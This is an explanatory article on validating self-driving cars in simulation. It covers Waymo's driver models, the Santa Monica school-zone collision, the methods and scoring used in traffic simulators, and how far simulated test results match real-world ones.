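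In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a broader model of its own, ReD (Reference Driver), which it describes as a benchmark for a careful and competent human. ReD simulates a driver who keeps predicting what other people will do and changes plan when events become surprising enough. It models both the driver's choice of manoeuvre and its timing, and doesn't need analysts to mark the start of each danger by hand. Waymo says ReD can also model a driver who anticipates risks, which NIEON lacks. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the method.

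The published evidence is narrower. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, compared the model with human data in three situations, none involving a pedestrian: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning right into the driver's path. They fitted the model by hand to the first two situations, then kept the same settings for the third to check whether it generalised.

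In one version of the oncoming-car test, the other car headed straight at the driver, leaving no clear escape route. The model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Most of the human participants crashed too, so this is a good result for a model of human behaviour, but it sets a poor standard for a self-driving car. When Schumann and colleagues let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%, so some of those crashes were avoidable. A regulator would have to decide whether "competent" means as good as people are in such an emergency, or as good as they could be with more time to think.

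### The collision in Santa Monica

After a crash outside a California school, the difference between reacting well and driving carefully became a practical question. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica and turned onto 24th Street. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

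A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane, went around the front of it and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, about 40 feet past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

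Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", presumably NIEON, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents the difference as evidence of the car's safety benefit.

The claim about reaction time is plausible. With steady braking at 8 m/s², a car slows from 17 to 6 mph in about 3.2 metres and from 17 to 14 mph in about 1.2 metres. The Waymo car would therefore have needed to start braking only about a quarter of a second before the modelled human.

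But if the modelled human was given the car's speed, as NIEON was in the Chandler study, the comparison assumes that a careful driver would also have been going 17 mph. NHTSA questions that assumption in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation. The agency notes the other children, the crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

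If the Waymo car had approached at 15 mph instead of 17 and braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253, which is more than the square of 15 (225). The modelled human driver brakes later and slows only from 17 to 14 mph, which reduces the square by 93. If that driver had approached at 10 mph and braked from the same later point, the car would have hit her at less than 3 mph. At 9 mph, it would have stopped in time.

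| Approach speed | Impact speed, braking where Waymo's car did | Impact speed, braking where the modelled human did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | No impact | 11 mph |
| 10 mph | No impact | Under 3 mph |
| 9 mph | No impact | No impact |

These figures are calculated with the girl in the same place, but a slower car would also have reached her later. She was crossing from the car's left and had almost cleared its path, so a short delay might have prevented the collision. A human with slower reactions could therefore have done better than Waymo's car by approaching more slowly. It is debatable whether a competent and careful driver would have done so, and the model can't be used to settle this because its starting speed is fixed at 17 mph. The car was well below the speed limit, and many good drivers would probably have gone just as fast.

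NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on January 28, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's system. It planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys posted speed limits there and what the car did after the impact. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a separate recall query that NHTSA opened in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The NTSB is also investigating the Santa Monica crash and intends to issue safety recommendations. Its preliminary account, released on March 3, 2026, does not determine the probable cause.

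## How is city traffic simulated?

Waymo's figure of 14 mph for an attentive human driver in Santa Monica came from a model, as did most of the scenario results described so far. Every simulated test combines recorded and modelled elements. Methods differ in which elements are recorded and which are modelled, and this largely determines how strongly a pass supports a claim of safety.

Take a near miss that a test car has recorded on the shopping street. The car is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) behind a cyclist who is doing 4 m/s. When she is 6 metres ahead, she swings out around a double-parked van. The car starts to brake half a second later, at 4 m/s², and has slowed to her speed by the time it is 2 metres from her back wheel. The developer now has a new version of the software and wants to know how it would have handled the same moment. There are four main ways to find out:

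| Method | Taken from the recording | Modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the log | The sensor data and everyone's movements, including the car's | Nothing, but the new software's decisions have no effect |
| Let the car deviate from the log | Other people's movements | The car's movements |
| Add road users who react | The street and everyone's starting position | Everyone's movements after the start |
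| Generate new sensor data | The street layout and some of its appearance | Everyone's movements, and what the cameras and lidar detect |

### When the car leaves the recorded path

In a plain replay, engineers feed the recorded camera and lidar data to the new software and check, for example, whether it detects the cyclist sooner. This is a good test of perception because the data are real, but the software's decisions can't change the recording. If it decides to brake earlier, the next image still shows the street from wherever the old version had taken the car, so plain replay is a poor test of driving.

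To test the driving, engineers need closed-loop simulation, in which the software's actions change what it senses next and how other people respond. A simpler approximation moves only the car and replays everyone else's recorded paths. This works while the car stays close to its original path. But if the new software pauses for less time further up the street and arrives one second earlier, the car is 8 metres further on, level with the cyclist when she swings out. The recorded cyclist does not respond to the car, so she rides into its side. The simulation reports a collision, even though a real cyclist might have heard the car and waited behind the van.

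The same flaw can produce a false pass, a test that the car passes in simulation but would fail in reality. For example, an oncoming bus driver may have slowed down in the recording in response to the old software. The replayed bus slows at the same spot every time, so the new software gets a gap that a real driver might not have given it. False failures are probably more common. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) say in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones, because they never change their route for anyone.

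Waymo addressed this problem by modelling how other people would have responded. It used the model to analyse operators' takeovers and also applied it to whole recorded drives. Waymo (2020) acknowledged that such modelling is harder for pedestrians and cyclists than for drivers. It also said that neither simulation nor real driving was enough on its own to decide confidently to release a car.

### Road users who react

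The oldest models of other drivers are sets of rules. A simulated driver speeds up towards a preferred speed, slows down as the gap ahead closes, and changes lanes when the next lane is moving faster and has room. These rules reproduce the flow of traffic reasonably well, but they make simulated drivers brake if the self-driving car pulls out in front of them, and Montali and colleagues find such drivers too accommodating.

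Rule-following drivers also hardly ever crash. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested a simple automated car in SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, and recorded no accidents. SUMO's designers built it for accident-free traffic, so this result did not show that the car was safe. In traffic modelled on real driving data, the same car had 276 accidents, or 5.5 per 100,000 runs of 400 metres each.

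One remedy is to add driver errors. In the Michigan simulation that tested Autoware, Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small chance, at every time step, of ignoring a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign for a while. To match local crash records, they assumed that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to how often drivers make it. This simplifies the calculation but can't be right for every crash. If a collision happens only when two drivers are inattentive at once, doubling everyone's inattention makes such collisions four times as common.

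Most newer models learn from recordings of traffic instead of following rules. An imitation model takes the last second or so of traffic as input, predicts what each person will do next, moves everyone forward a fraction of a second and predicts again from its own output. This produces much more varied behaviour than rules do, but small errors feed into the next prediction, so the traffic can drift into situations the training data never contained.

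The realism of a simulation also depends on whether the model predicts people separately or together. Suppose the cyclist and the bus driver both want the gap beside the van, and each takes it half the time. A model that predicts them independently sends both into the gap in a quarter of its runs, but in reality one nearly always waits for the other. A model that predicts them together can learn this dependence. Frequent updates also help, because a simulated bus driver who observes the cyclist's new position ten times a second still has time to brake.

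### Scoring realism

The best-known test of these models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that Waymo launched in 2023. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The organisers then use those simulations to estimate how likely the real outcome was.

For the cyclist's speed, they sort all the simulated speeds into bins. If a quarter of them fall in the same bin as her recorded speed at some moment, that moment gets a likelihood of 0.25. The score for the whole run is

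m = exp((1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

where pₜ is the likelihood at step t and T is the number of steps. If pₜ is 0.25 for half of the run and 0.04 for the other half, m is 0.10. The overall realism score is a weighted average of such results for speed, acceleration, distance to other objects, collisions, leaving the road and a few other measures.

In the first year, the best entry scored 0.645. The real recording, submitted as if it were 32 simulations, scored only 0.722 because the bins pool speeds from different moments. The scoring has since changed, so results from different years are not comparable. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, below the best learned models but perhaps closer to them than its robotic driving behavior would suggest.

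A simulator can score well and still produce some very odd driving. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned simulators that scored about 0.76. In their simulations, 3.1% and 3.4% of moving road users were in a collision within eight seconds, compared with 0.56% in the recordings. This is partly because the recording car can't detect everything. If a driver brakes for an obstacle that its sensors missed, the log shows a stop for no apparent reason, and the model learns to do the same. In one case, a simulated vehicle that stopped in the middle of an empty road scored 0.61, while a version that sensibly kept going scored 0.51.

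Wang and colleagues built an add-on that checks each possible next move before the simulator makes it. It cut the collision rate from 3.4% to 2.5%, but the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. They argue that a fault in the scoring partly explains the drop, and the stopped vehicle is evidence for this.

*How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* (Cornelisse) reports that collisions and leaving the road make up half of the leaderboard score. The scoring records only whether each event happened in a run, so ten collisions count the same as one. In a sample of 5,000 recorded scenes, 4.2% of the paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, almost certainly because of labelling errors. A hypothetical driver that copied the recorded humans exactly, except that it never collided or left the road, would score 0.72 and rank 35th out of 36. Developers trying to gain the last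 few hundredths of a point may therefore be fitting their models to errors in the data.

Under the rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the challenge's official page, the simulation leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the first step. This is the most serious omission for a crowded street, because a model could win without ever producing a pedestrian who steps out from in front of a parked van.

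### Why crashes are harder to imitate than traffic

A model that learns from ordinary driving sees very few crashes, so it can match nearly everything people do and still be badly wrong about the moments that matter most for safety. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) showed how wrong such a model can be in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, using a commercial model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The model's vehicles came close to colliding about as often as those at real junctions, a much closer match than a rule-based model achieved.

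Each junction was simulated for five hours. The learned model produced no crashes at three of the junctions. At the other two, its crashes scaled up to 1,752 and 47,304 a year, compared with police-recorded averages of 0.67 and 2.67. The lower simulated figure comes from a single crash, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation because, at the real crash rate, the chance of seeing even one crash in five hours is about 1 in 2,600. The absence of crashes at the other three junctions is uninformative, because even a perfect simulator would almost certainly have produced none in that time. The rule-based model produced no crashes at any junction.

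The simulated near misses were more useful. Liu, Prato and Markkula fitted a curve to the shortest times to collision and extended it to zero, the point at which two vehicles touch. All five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates when they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the hours. The test was fairly easy to pass, since at a junction with one recorded crash a year, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year counted as correct. The method also estimates how often crashes happen without producing believable ones, so it doesn't supply the simulated driver mistakes that a developer needs to test how a car reacts to them.

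*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralNDE, a system that simulates a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors had recorded the traffic. A joint model predicts the movements of up to 32 vehicles, and a second component checks whether these movements would lead to a conflict. If they would, the system usually corrects them, but it lets some dangerous moves go ahead, with a probability that Yan and colleagues tuned until the simulated crashes matched the real ones in number and type.

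Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE's vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The model was tuned to produce this match, so the match is weak evidence that it would predict crashes anywhere else. The near misses are more convincing, because the simulation closely reproduced how near vehicles came to each other and how soon one vehicle entered a patch of road after another had left it. Yan and colleagues also warn that people may drive differently around an automated car. If they do, even a model that perfectly matches human traffic could be wrong once the car under test joins the traffic.

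### Simulating what the sensors detect

All these models represent road users as boxes moving on a map, so, like the Autoware test, they can't show whether the car would have detected the cyclist. To test detection, engineers have to generate the camera images and lidar returns that the car would have received along its new path.

The traditional method is physics-based rendering. Engineers build a three-dimensional model of a street, and software calculates how light reaches the camera and how laser pulses bounce back. They can put a low sun behind a cyclist or dress the cyclist in black, and they know exactly what they changed. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that errors can come from both the street model and the sensor model. A spotless simulated van may be easier to detect than a dirty real one, and a simulated lidar may handle wet clothing badly even if the street model is perfect.

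Neural reconstruction instead uses a learned model to build a three-dimensional version of the real street from the car's recorded sensor data and render it from new positions. The result can look almost like a photograph, and it keeps details such as the dirt on the van. The method works well if the new software drives half a metre to the left of the old path. If the car pulls out much earlier, its cameras should see around the van from an angle that the recording doesn't contain. Waymo's *The Waymo World Model* (2026) says that reconstructed scenes break down visually in such cases.

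Waymo uses a generative world model to fill in what a recording lacks. The company announced the model on February 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge collection of videos and generates interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's path, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a change, such as snow or nightfall, in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

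Waymo has shown generated scenes of a flooded cul-de-sac, a tornado and an elephant on the road, as well as a real encounter with a wrong-way driver that continues into generated footage. It has also shown longer scenes, which are harder to generate because image quality tends to deteriorate over time. Waymo's announcement describes the results as highly realistic but gives no measurements, such as how often the driving software detects a generated cyclist compared with a real one at the same distance. For simulating a near miss, that comparison matters far more than whether the street looks right to a person.

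Generated scenes are still useful for finding problems. If the car drives into a simulated flood, engineers have a possible fault to investigate. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may show a cyclist more clearly than a real camera would. Waymo also trains its software on these scenes, so the software could handle generated cyclists better than real ones.

### From software to a real car

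Developers usually replace the modelled parts with real ones in stages. In model-in-the-loop tests, the driving logic and the street are both models. In software-in-the-loop tests, the actual driving software runs against a simulated street, usually on ordinary computers. Many of the tests above work this way.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests add physical parts, such as the car's own computer, and feed them simulated inputs. They can reveal delays that don't appear when the software runs on a fast server. In the near miss, if the onboard computer takes 0.2 seconds longer than the simulation assumed, the car gets another 0.8 metres closer to the cyclist before it brakes. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car drives on a track and responds to a virtual cyclist. If the road is damp and the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, it needs a further 0.7 metres to stop. Together, these problems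 reduce the 2 metres in the recording to about half a metre, and neither would have appeared in a software test with the original assumptions.

The names of these stages indicate only roughly what is real and what is simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend specifying this separately for each part of a test: the street, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, the brakes and steering, and the onboard computer. Two vehicle-in-the-loop tests can differ in half of these. For example, one may use the car's real cameras, while the other sends a list of objects straight to the planning software.

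On a closed course, the van, the road and the sensors are all real, though the cyclist is usually a dummy that follows a script. Waymo uses such tests partly to check its simulator, for example by testing whether a real car slows as quickly as the simulated one when it brakes hard.

Physical tests also simulate some conditions, such as rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a test site where operators set the artificial rain to 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour, but the rain that fell averaged about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. In another experiment it cites, the number of lidar points returned by a target fell as the rain got heavier but partly recovered at the heaviest setting, apparently because different nozzles produced different drops. A car that passes a test labelled "50 millimetres an hour" may therefore have faced much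 lighter rain. Public roads have real rain and real cyclists, but testers cannot produce near misses there on demand, and it would be unethical to try.

### What billions of simulated miles amount to

In February 2026, Waymo reported "billions of miles" of simulated driving, compared with nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads. It had also reported billions of simulated miles in 2020, when its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads. These totals are too vague to show how much its simulated driving has grown.

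Even a precise total of simulated miles wouldn't help much, because a test in deliberately dangerous traffic provides more evidence than an ordinary one. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), 6.76 million overtaking tests of this kind gave the same precision as 121 million ordinary ones. A company could also add a billion miles to its total overnight by simulating empty roads, which would provide little evidence of safety in dense traffic.

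Kalra and Paddock's formula is valid for simulated miles only if they are a fair sample of real driving. In that case, a billion miles without a death would give an upper limit of about 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly a quarter of the human rate. Miles from a list of hand-picked scenarios are not a fair sample, and *TeraSim* calls crash rates based on such lists unreliable for that reason. Miles in traffic where nobody makes a mistake are not a fair sample either. As with importance sampling, running more miles doesn't correct an error in the traffic model.

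Details of how a developer tested the near miss would be much more useful than a mileage total. The developer could publish how many variations the current software was tested on, what determined whether the simulated cyclist swung out, how often the car hit the cyclist, and how many of the simulated runs it repeated on a track.

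## How well do simulated results match real ones?

A pass in simulation is evidence of safety only if the car would also have passed on a real street. The difference between a simulated result and the real one is called the reality gap. To measure it, engineers have to run the same test in simulation and in the real world.

### From a modelling error to a wrong verdict

Every simulator contains errors, but most are harmless. An error in the simulated camera images, for example, matters only if it changes what the ADS perceives enough to change what the car does and, as a result, the test verdict. Errors in the modelled brakes or in other people's modelled behaviour can affect the test without changing what the ADS perceives, but they too matter only if they change the verdict.

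In the near miss on the shopping street, the car began to brake half a second after the cyclist swung out and ended up 2 metres from her back wheel. Suppose a simulator reproduces that result, but its cyclist is slightly easier to detect than a real one, and on a real street the new software would need 0.7 seconds to respond. The car is closing on her at 4 m/s, so the extra 0.2 seconds would bring it 0.8 metres closer, leaving a gap of 1.2 metres. The error doesn't change the verdict if the pass criterion is a gap of at least 1 metre, but if the criterion is 1.5 metres, the car passes in simulation and fails on the street.

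How realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to whether its test results are correct. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can change the test result when the car is close to a braking threshold. They also note that a learned model can respond differently to real and synthetic images that look alike.

### False passes and false alarms

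A false alarm, the opposite of a false pass, is a test that the car fails in simulation but would pass in reality. False passes are more dangerous because they can lead the company to release a car with an undetected fault. False alarms waste engineers' time and may lead them to change good software to suit an inaccurate simulator.

In the following invented example, a developer runs 1,000 scenarios in simulation and somehow also knows how the car would do in each of them in reality:

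| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Passes in simulation | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The simulator gives the correct result in 943 scenarios, or 94%. A useless simulator that passed the car every time would be correct more often, in 98% of scenarios.

Before any simulation, there is a 2% chance that the car would fail a randomly chosen scenario in reality. If the car fails the scenario in simulation, that chance rises to about 20% (12 in 61). If it passes, the chance falls only to about 0.85% (8 in 939). This simulator is therefore quite good at finding faults but much worse at showing that a scenario is safe.

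The developer could make the simulated test stricter, for example by requiring a wider gap. Suppose the test then catches 18 of the 20 real failures but also wrongly fails 200 good scenarios. A scenario that passes in simulation now has only a 0.26% chance (2 in 782) of failing in reality, but engineers have 218 simulated failures to investigate, of which 200 are false alarms. That trade-off could suit a company deciding whether to release a car, but not a team that wants to check a small software change by the end of the day. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error, so that readers can see how much reducing one increased the other.

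To fill in this table, a real developer must repeat scenarios on a track or road, including some that the car passed in simulation. Engineers have reason to repeat the failures, which they want to fix, but they can find false passes only by repeating passes. In the invented example, the developer would have to repeat about 290 randomly chosen passes to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the eight false ones.

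### What researchers have studied

Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped the research on this problem in October 2026. They started with 4,195 publications and selected 235 studies that measure the reality gap in testing or try to reduce it. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce it, and 76 of those also measure it. The other 56 only measure it.

Perception is the most common subject, with 84 studies addressing it alone. Another 51 address only the test scenario, 21 only the car's physical response to steering and braking, and 15 only the behaviour of other road users. None focuses mainly on the gap in localization, the car's estimate of its own position, although seven include it among their specific targets. This omission is worrying for city driving, because tall buildings can disrupt satellite positioning and an error of half a metre matters when a car passes close to a van.

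The mapping sorts most of the measurements into four families: what the sensors and perception software report, how the ADS drives, how the vehicle physically moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measurements from at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Just 34 studies measure safety outcomes. A study that measures only how well software detects simulated pedestrians can't show whether a detection error would have caused a crash.

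Using all four families doesn't prove the connection either, since a study could measure image quality in one experiment and collisions in another. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many studies trace an error through to a changed verdict. They conclude that reducing one discrepancy is not enough to make test results credible, because the remaining errors may be too large. Fifteen of the studies that propose a way to reduce the gap do not substantively evaluate whether it works.

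The mapping covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out companies' unpublished measurements. It is good evidence that the public research is thin, but it reveals little about how accurate the best private simulators are. Outsiders would also struggle to check much of the public research, since 188 of the 235 studies report no publicly available code, data or other material. The mapping does not rank the studies by quality, and it does not conclude that simulation is useless or that the gap between simulated and real results must disappear before simulation can help.

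### Simulation against a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared verdicts from simulated and real tests. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the pause. The car used Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

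A run counted as safe if the centre of the car always stayed more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The car broke this rule in about 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. The team then chose seven of the tests to repeat on the real track with a modified Lincoln sedan and a pedestrian dummy: two that the car had failed, three that it had passed but that lay close to failures, and two surrounded by other passes. They ran each test several times:

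| Simulated result | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Fail | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Pass, near failures | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Pass, near failures | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Pass, near failures | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Pass, among passes | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
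| Pass, among passes | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Eight runs on the track recreated failures found in simulation. Five were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. This strongly supports using simulation to find faults, because randomly chosen tests would probably have produced far fewer unsafe runs.

The evidence about passes is much weaker. Fourteen of the 15 runs were safe, but with so few runs the true share of unsafe ones could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The unsafe run was a very near miss, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. That simulated distance was larger than in one of the tests the team considered robustly safe, so a wide margin in simulation did not guarantee one on the track. In this one case, the test's closeness to other failures was a better warning than its simulated distance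 from the dummy.

The track results also varied a great deal when the team repeated the same test. One test that failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs, so a single run could easily have made the simulated failure look like a false alarm. A fair comparison should therefore repeat each test in simulation and on the track, and compare how often the car fails in each.

Some of the gap came from the track test. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 units at the worst point, on a scale where one unit is a metre or a second. Repeat simulations of the same run also differed from one another by about 1 to 4 units. The simulator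 was deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or from the software connecting it to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

They also looked for the cause of each unsafe run. In one run, Apollo apparently failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the collision. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, including the false pass, it kept switching between yielding and going first. Small differences in timing could plausibly determine which it did in a given run, which would help explain why the simulator missed the problem.

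Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019, so these failure rates are weak evidence about today's robotaxis. The experiment still shows how much work such tests take. About eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, the 290 repeats in the invented example would take about 12 half days of driving, plus the time to set up each new scenario.

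### When the reference is also artificial

A track test is more realistic than software, but it still uses substitutes for real conditions, such as rain machines that don't produce the intensity they are set to. A single correction factor wouldn't always fix this, because a machine can produce too much rain at one setting and too little at another. In measurements that Xia and colleagues cite from PAVIN, a French fog and rain facility, the rain was too heavy at the lowest setting (about 19 millimetres an hour instead of 17) and too light at the highest (about 139 instead of 175).

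In a 2026 experiment, Xia and colleagues measured artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. They compared it with about 10,000 samples of real raindrop sizes and speeds, and with 728 samples of sensor performance in real rain. The artificial rain was uneven even at a single setting. The two most suitable test paths through it were equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres of real rain an hour, a difference of nearly 40%. They therefore recommend describing each path by its equivalent rainfall, with an uncertainty range and a score for how realistic the drops are. Otherwise, engineers could tune a software model to match the artificial rain perfectly, but it still would not match rain on a real street.

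Comparing two simulators is cheaper than a track test and can also expose problems. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar disagreement between two ways of simulating the same recorded scenes. Other road users followed fixed paths in the cheaper one and reacted in the other. At intersections, the two methods' results for how often the car came within a second of a collision had a correlation of only about 0.43 (1 would mean that either result perfectly predicts the other). In scenes near long vehicles, their results for how far the car strayed from a reference path had a correlation of 0.79. These figures come from different scenes, so they are not strictly comparable, but the weaker agreement was on close calls, which a safety tester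 most needs to get right.

Agreement between simulators is harder to interpret than disagreement. Suppose two simulators each miss 8 of the 20 real failures in the invented example. If their errors are independent, they will have only about three misses in common. If both use the same faulty model of how a lidar detects dark clothing, they may miss the same eight, and their agreement will make the false passes look more convincing. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore warn that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not show that simulators match reality when they agree with each other.

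### Using an imperfect simulator to save real miles

A developer that knows how closely its simulator matches reality can learn more from its real driving data. Luo and colleagues, most of whom work for the chipmaker NVIDIA, call their method for doing this Sim2Val. Suppose a company wants to know how close its car gets to other vehicles at intersections, on average. It has recorded 138 real events, but these may be quieter than usual, so it simulates them along with 781 others. If the car keeps a larger distance in the simulated 138 than in the other 781, the 138 were probably easy, and the company lowers the average distance it measured in real driving to compensate.

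The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it always makes the distance 3 metres too large, the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. The simulated distances only have to rise and fall with the real ones. The variance of the final estimate, which measures its random error, is:

variance = (σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

Here σ² is the variance of the real measurement across events, n is the number of events with both a real and a simulated result, k is the number of extra simulated events, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Without simulation, the variance of the estimate would be σ² / n.

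Luo and colleagues tested the method with real driving logs and an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. In the intersection example, the correction lowered the estimated average closest distance from 10.6 to 9.6 metres and cut the estimate's variance by 83%. They would have needed 807 events instead of 138 to get an estimate that precise from real driving alone.

That saving depends on an unusually high correlation. Putting lower values into the formula, with the same 138 paired events and 781 extra simulations, gives:

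| Correlation between simulated and real results | Number of real events that would give the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.988 (implied by the measured variances) | About 810 |
| 0.9 | 443 |
| 0.7 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 175 |
| 0.07 | 139 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation would make the 138 events only as informative as 184. Luo and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, when they tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands. Adding 400 simulations to 200 real tests reduced the variance by only about 0.3%. Training a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to about 0.62, but the training used 50 of the real tests, and the final variance was only about 6% below the original.

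Simulated pass-or-fail results can correlate weakly with real ones even when the simulator seems accurate. The hypothetical simulator that gave the right result 94% of the time has a correlation with real results of only about 0.32, so unlimited simulation with it would reduce the number of real tests needed by about 10%.

The method also assumes that the paired events and the extra simulations are fair samples of the driving the company wants to assess. Suppose the car's average closest distance is 10 metres in dry weather and 5 metres in rain, and 20% of its service is in rain. The true average is 9 metres, but if all the paired events and simulations are dry, the method will give an estimate of about 10. With the variance that Luo and colleagues achieved, adding the simulations to the real drives would narrow the 95% confidence interval from about 8–12 metres, which includes the true average,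 to about 9.2–10.8 metres, which excludes it.

Averages are also a limited guide to safety, because a car can keep a comfortable distance in nearly every encounter and still hit one pedestrian in 10,000. If none of the 138 paired events contains a crash, they can't show how well the simulator predicts crashes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance and suggest extending it to rare bad outcomes.

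### What the official credibility assessment requires

Regulators have to decide how much to trust a manufacturer's simulator without rebuilding it themselves. The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles set out a credibility assessment in Part 4 of Annex III. It covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the car and its operational design domain. The manufacturer has to collect the evidence in a "simulation handbook". For the near miss with the cyclist, the main duties could work like this:

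| What the manufacturer must do | What this could mean for the near miss |
|---|---|
| Explain its assumptions and the simulator's limits | State that nobody has checked the lidar model in heavy rain |
| Find the inputs that affect the results most | Vary the cyclist's speed, the response time and the brakes slightly, and see which changes the gap most |
| Compare simulated results with real ones | Check on a track whether the car detects a cyclist and starts to brake at the same moments |
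| Estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins where needed | If the gap could be wrong by 0.8 metres, require 2.3 metres in simulation to support a claim of 1.5 metres in reality |
| Keep track of versions and the team's training | Link each result to the simulator version that produced it |

The safety margin would have prevented the false pass at the start of this section, because the simulated gap of 2 metres is less than the required 2.3 metres. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating such results as unresolved, which gives developers a list of scenarios to test on a track first.

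The 2022 text sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses a tolerance and must justify it as acceptable for the purpose of the test. The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests, and approval can't rest on simulation alone.

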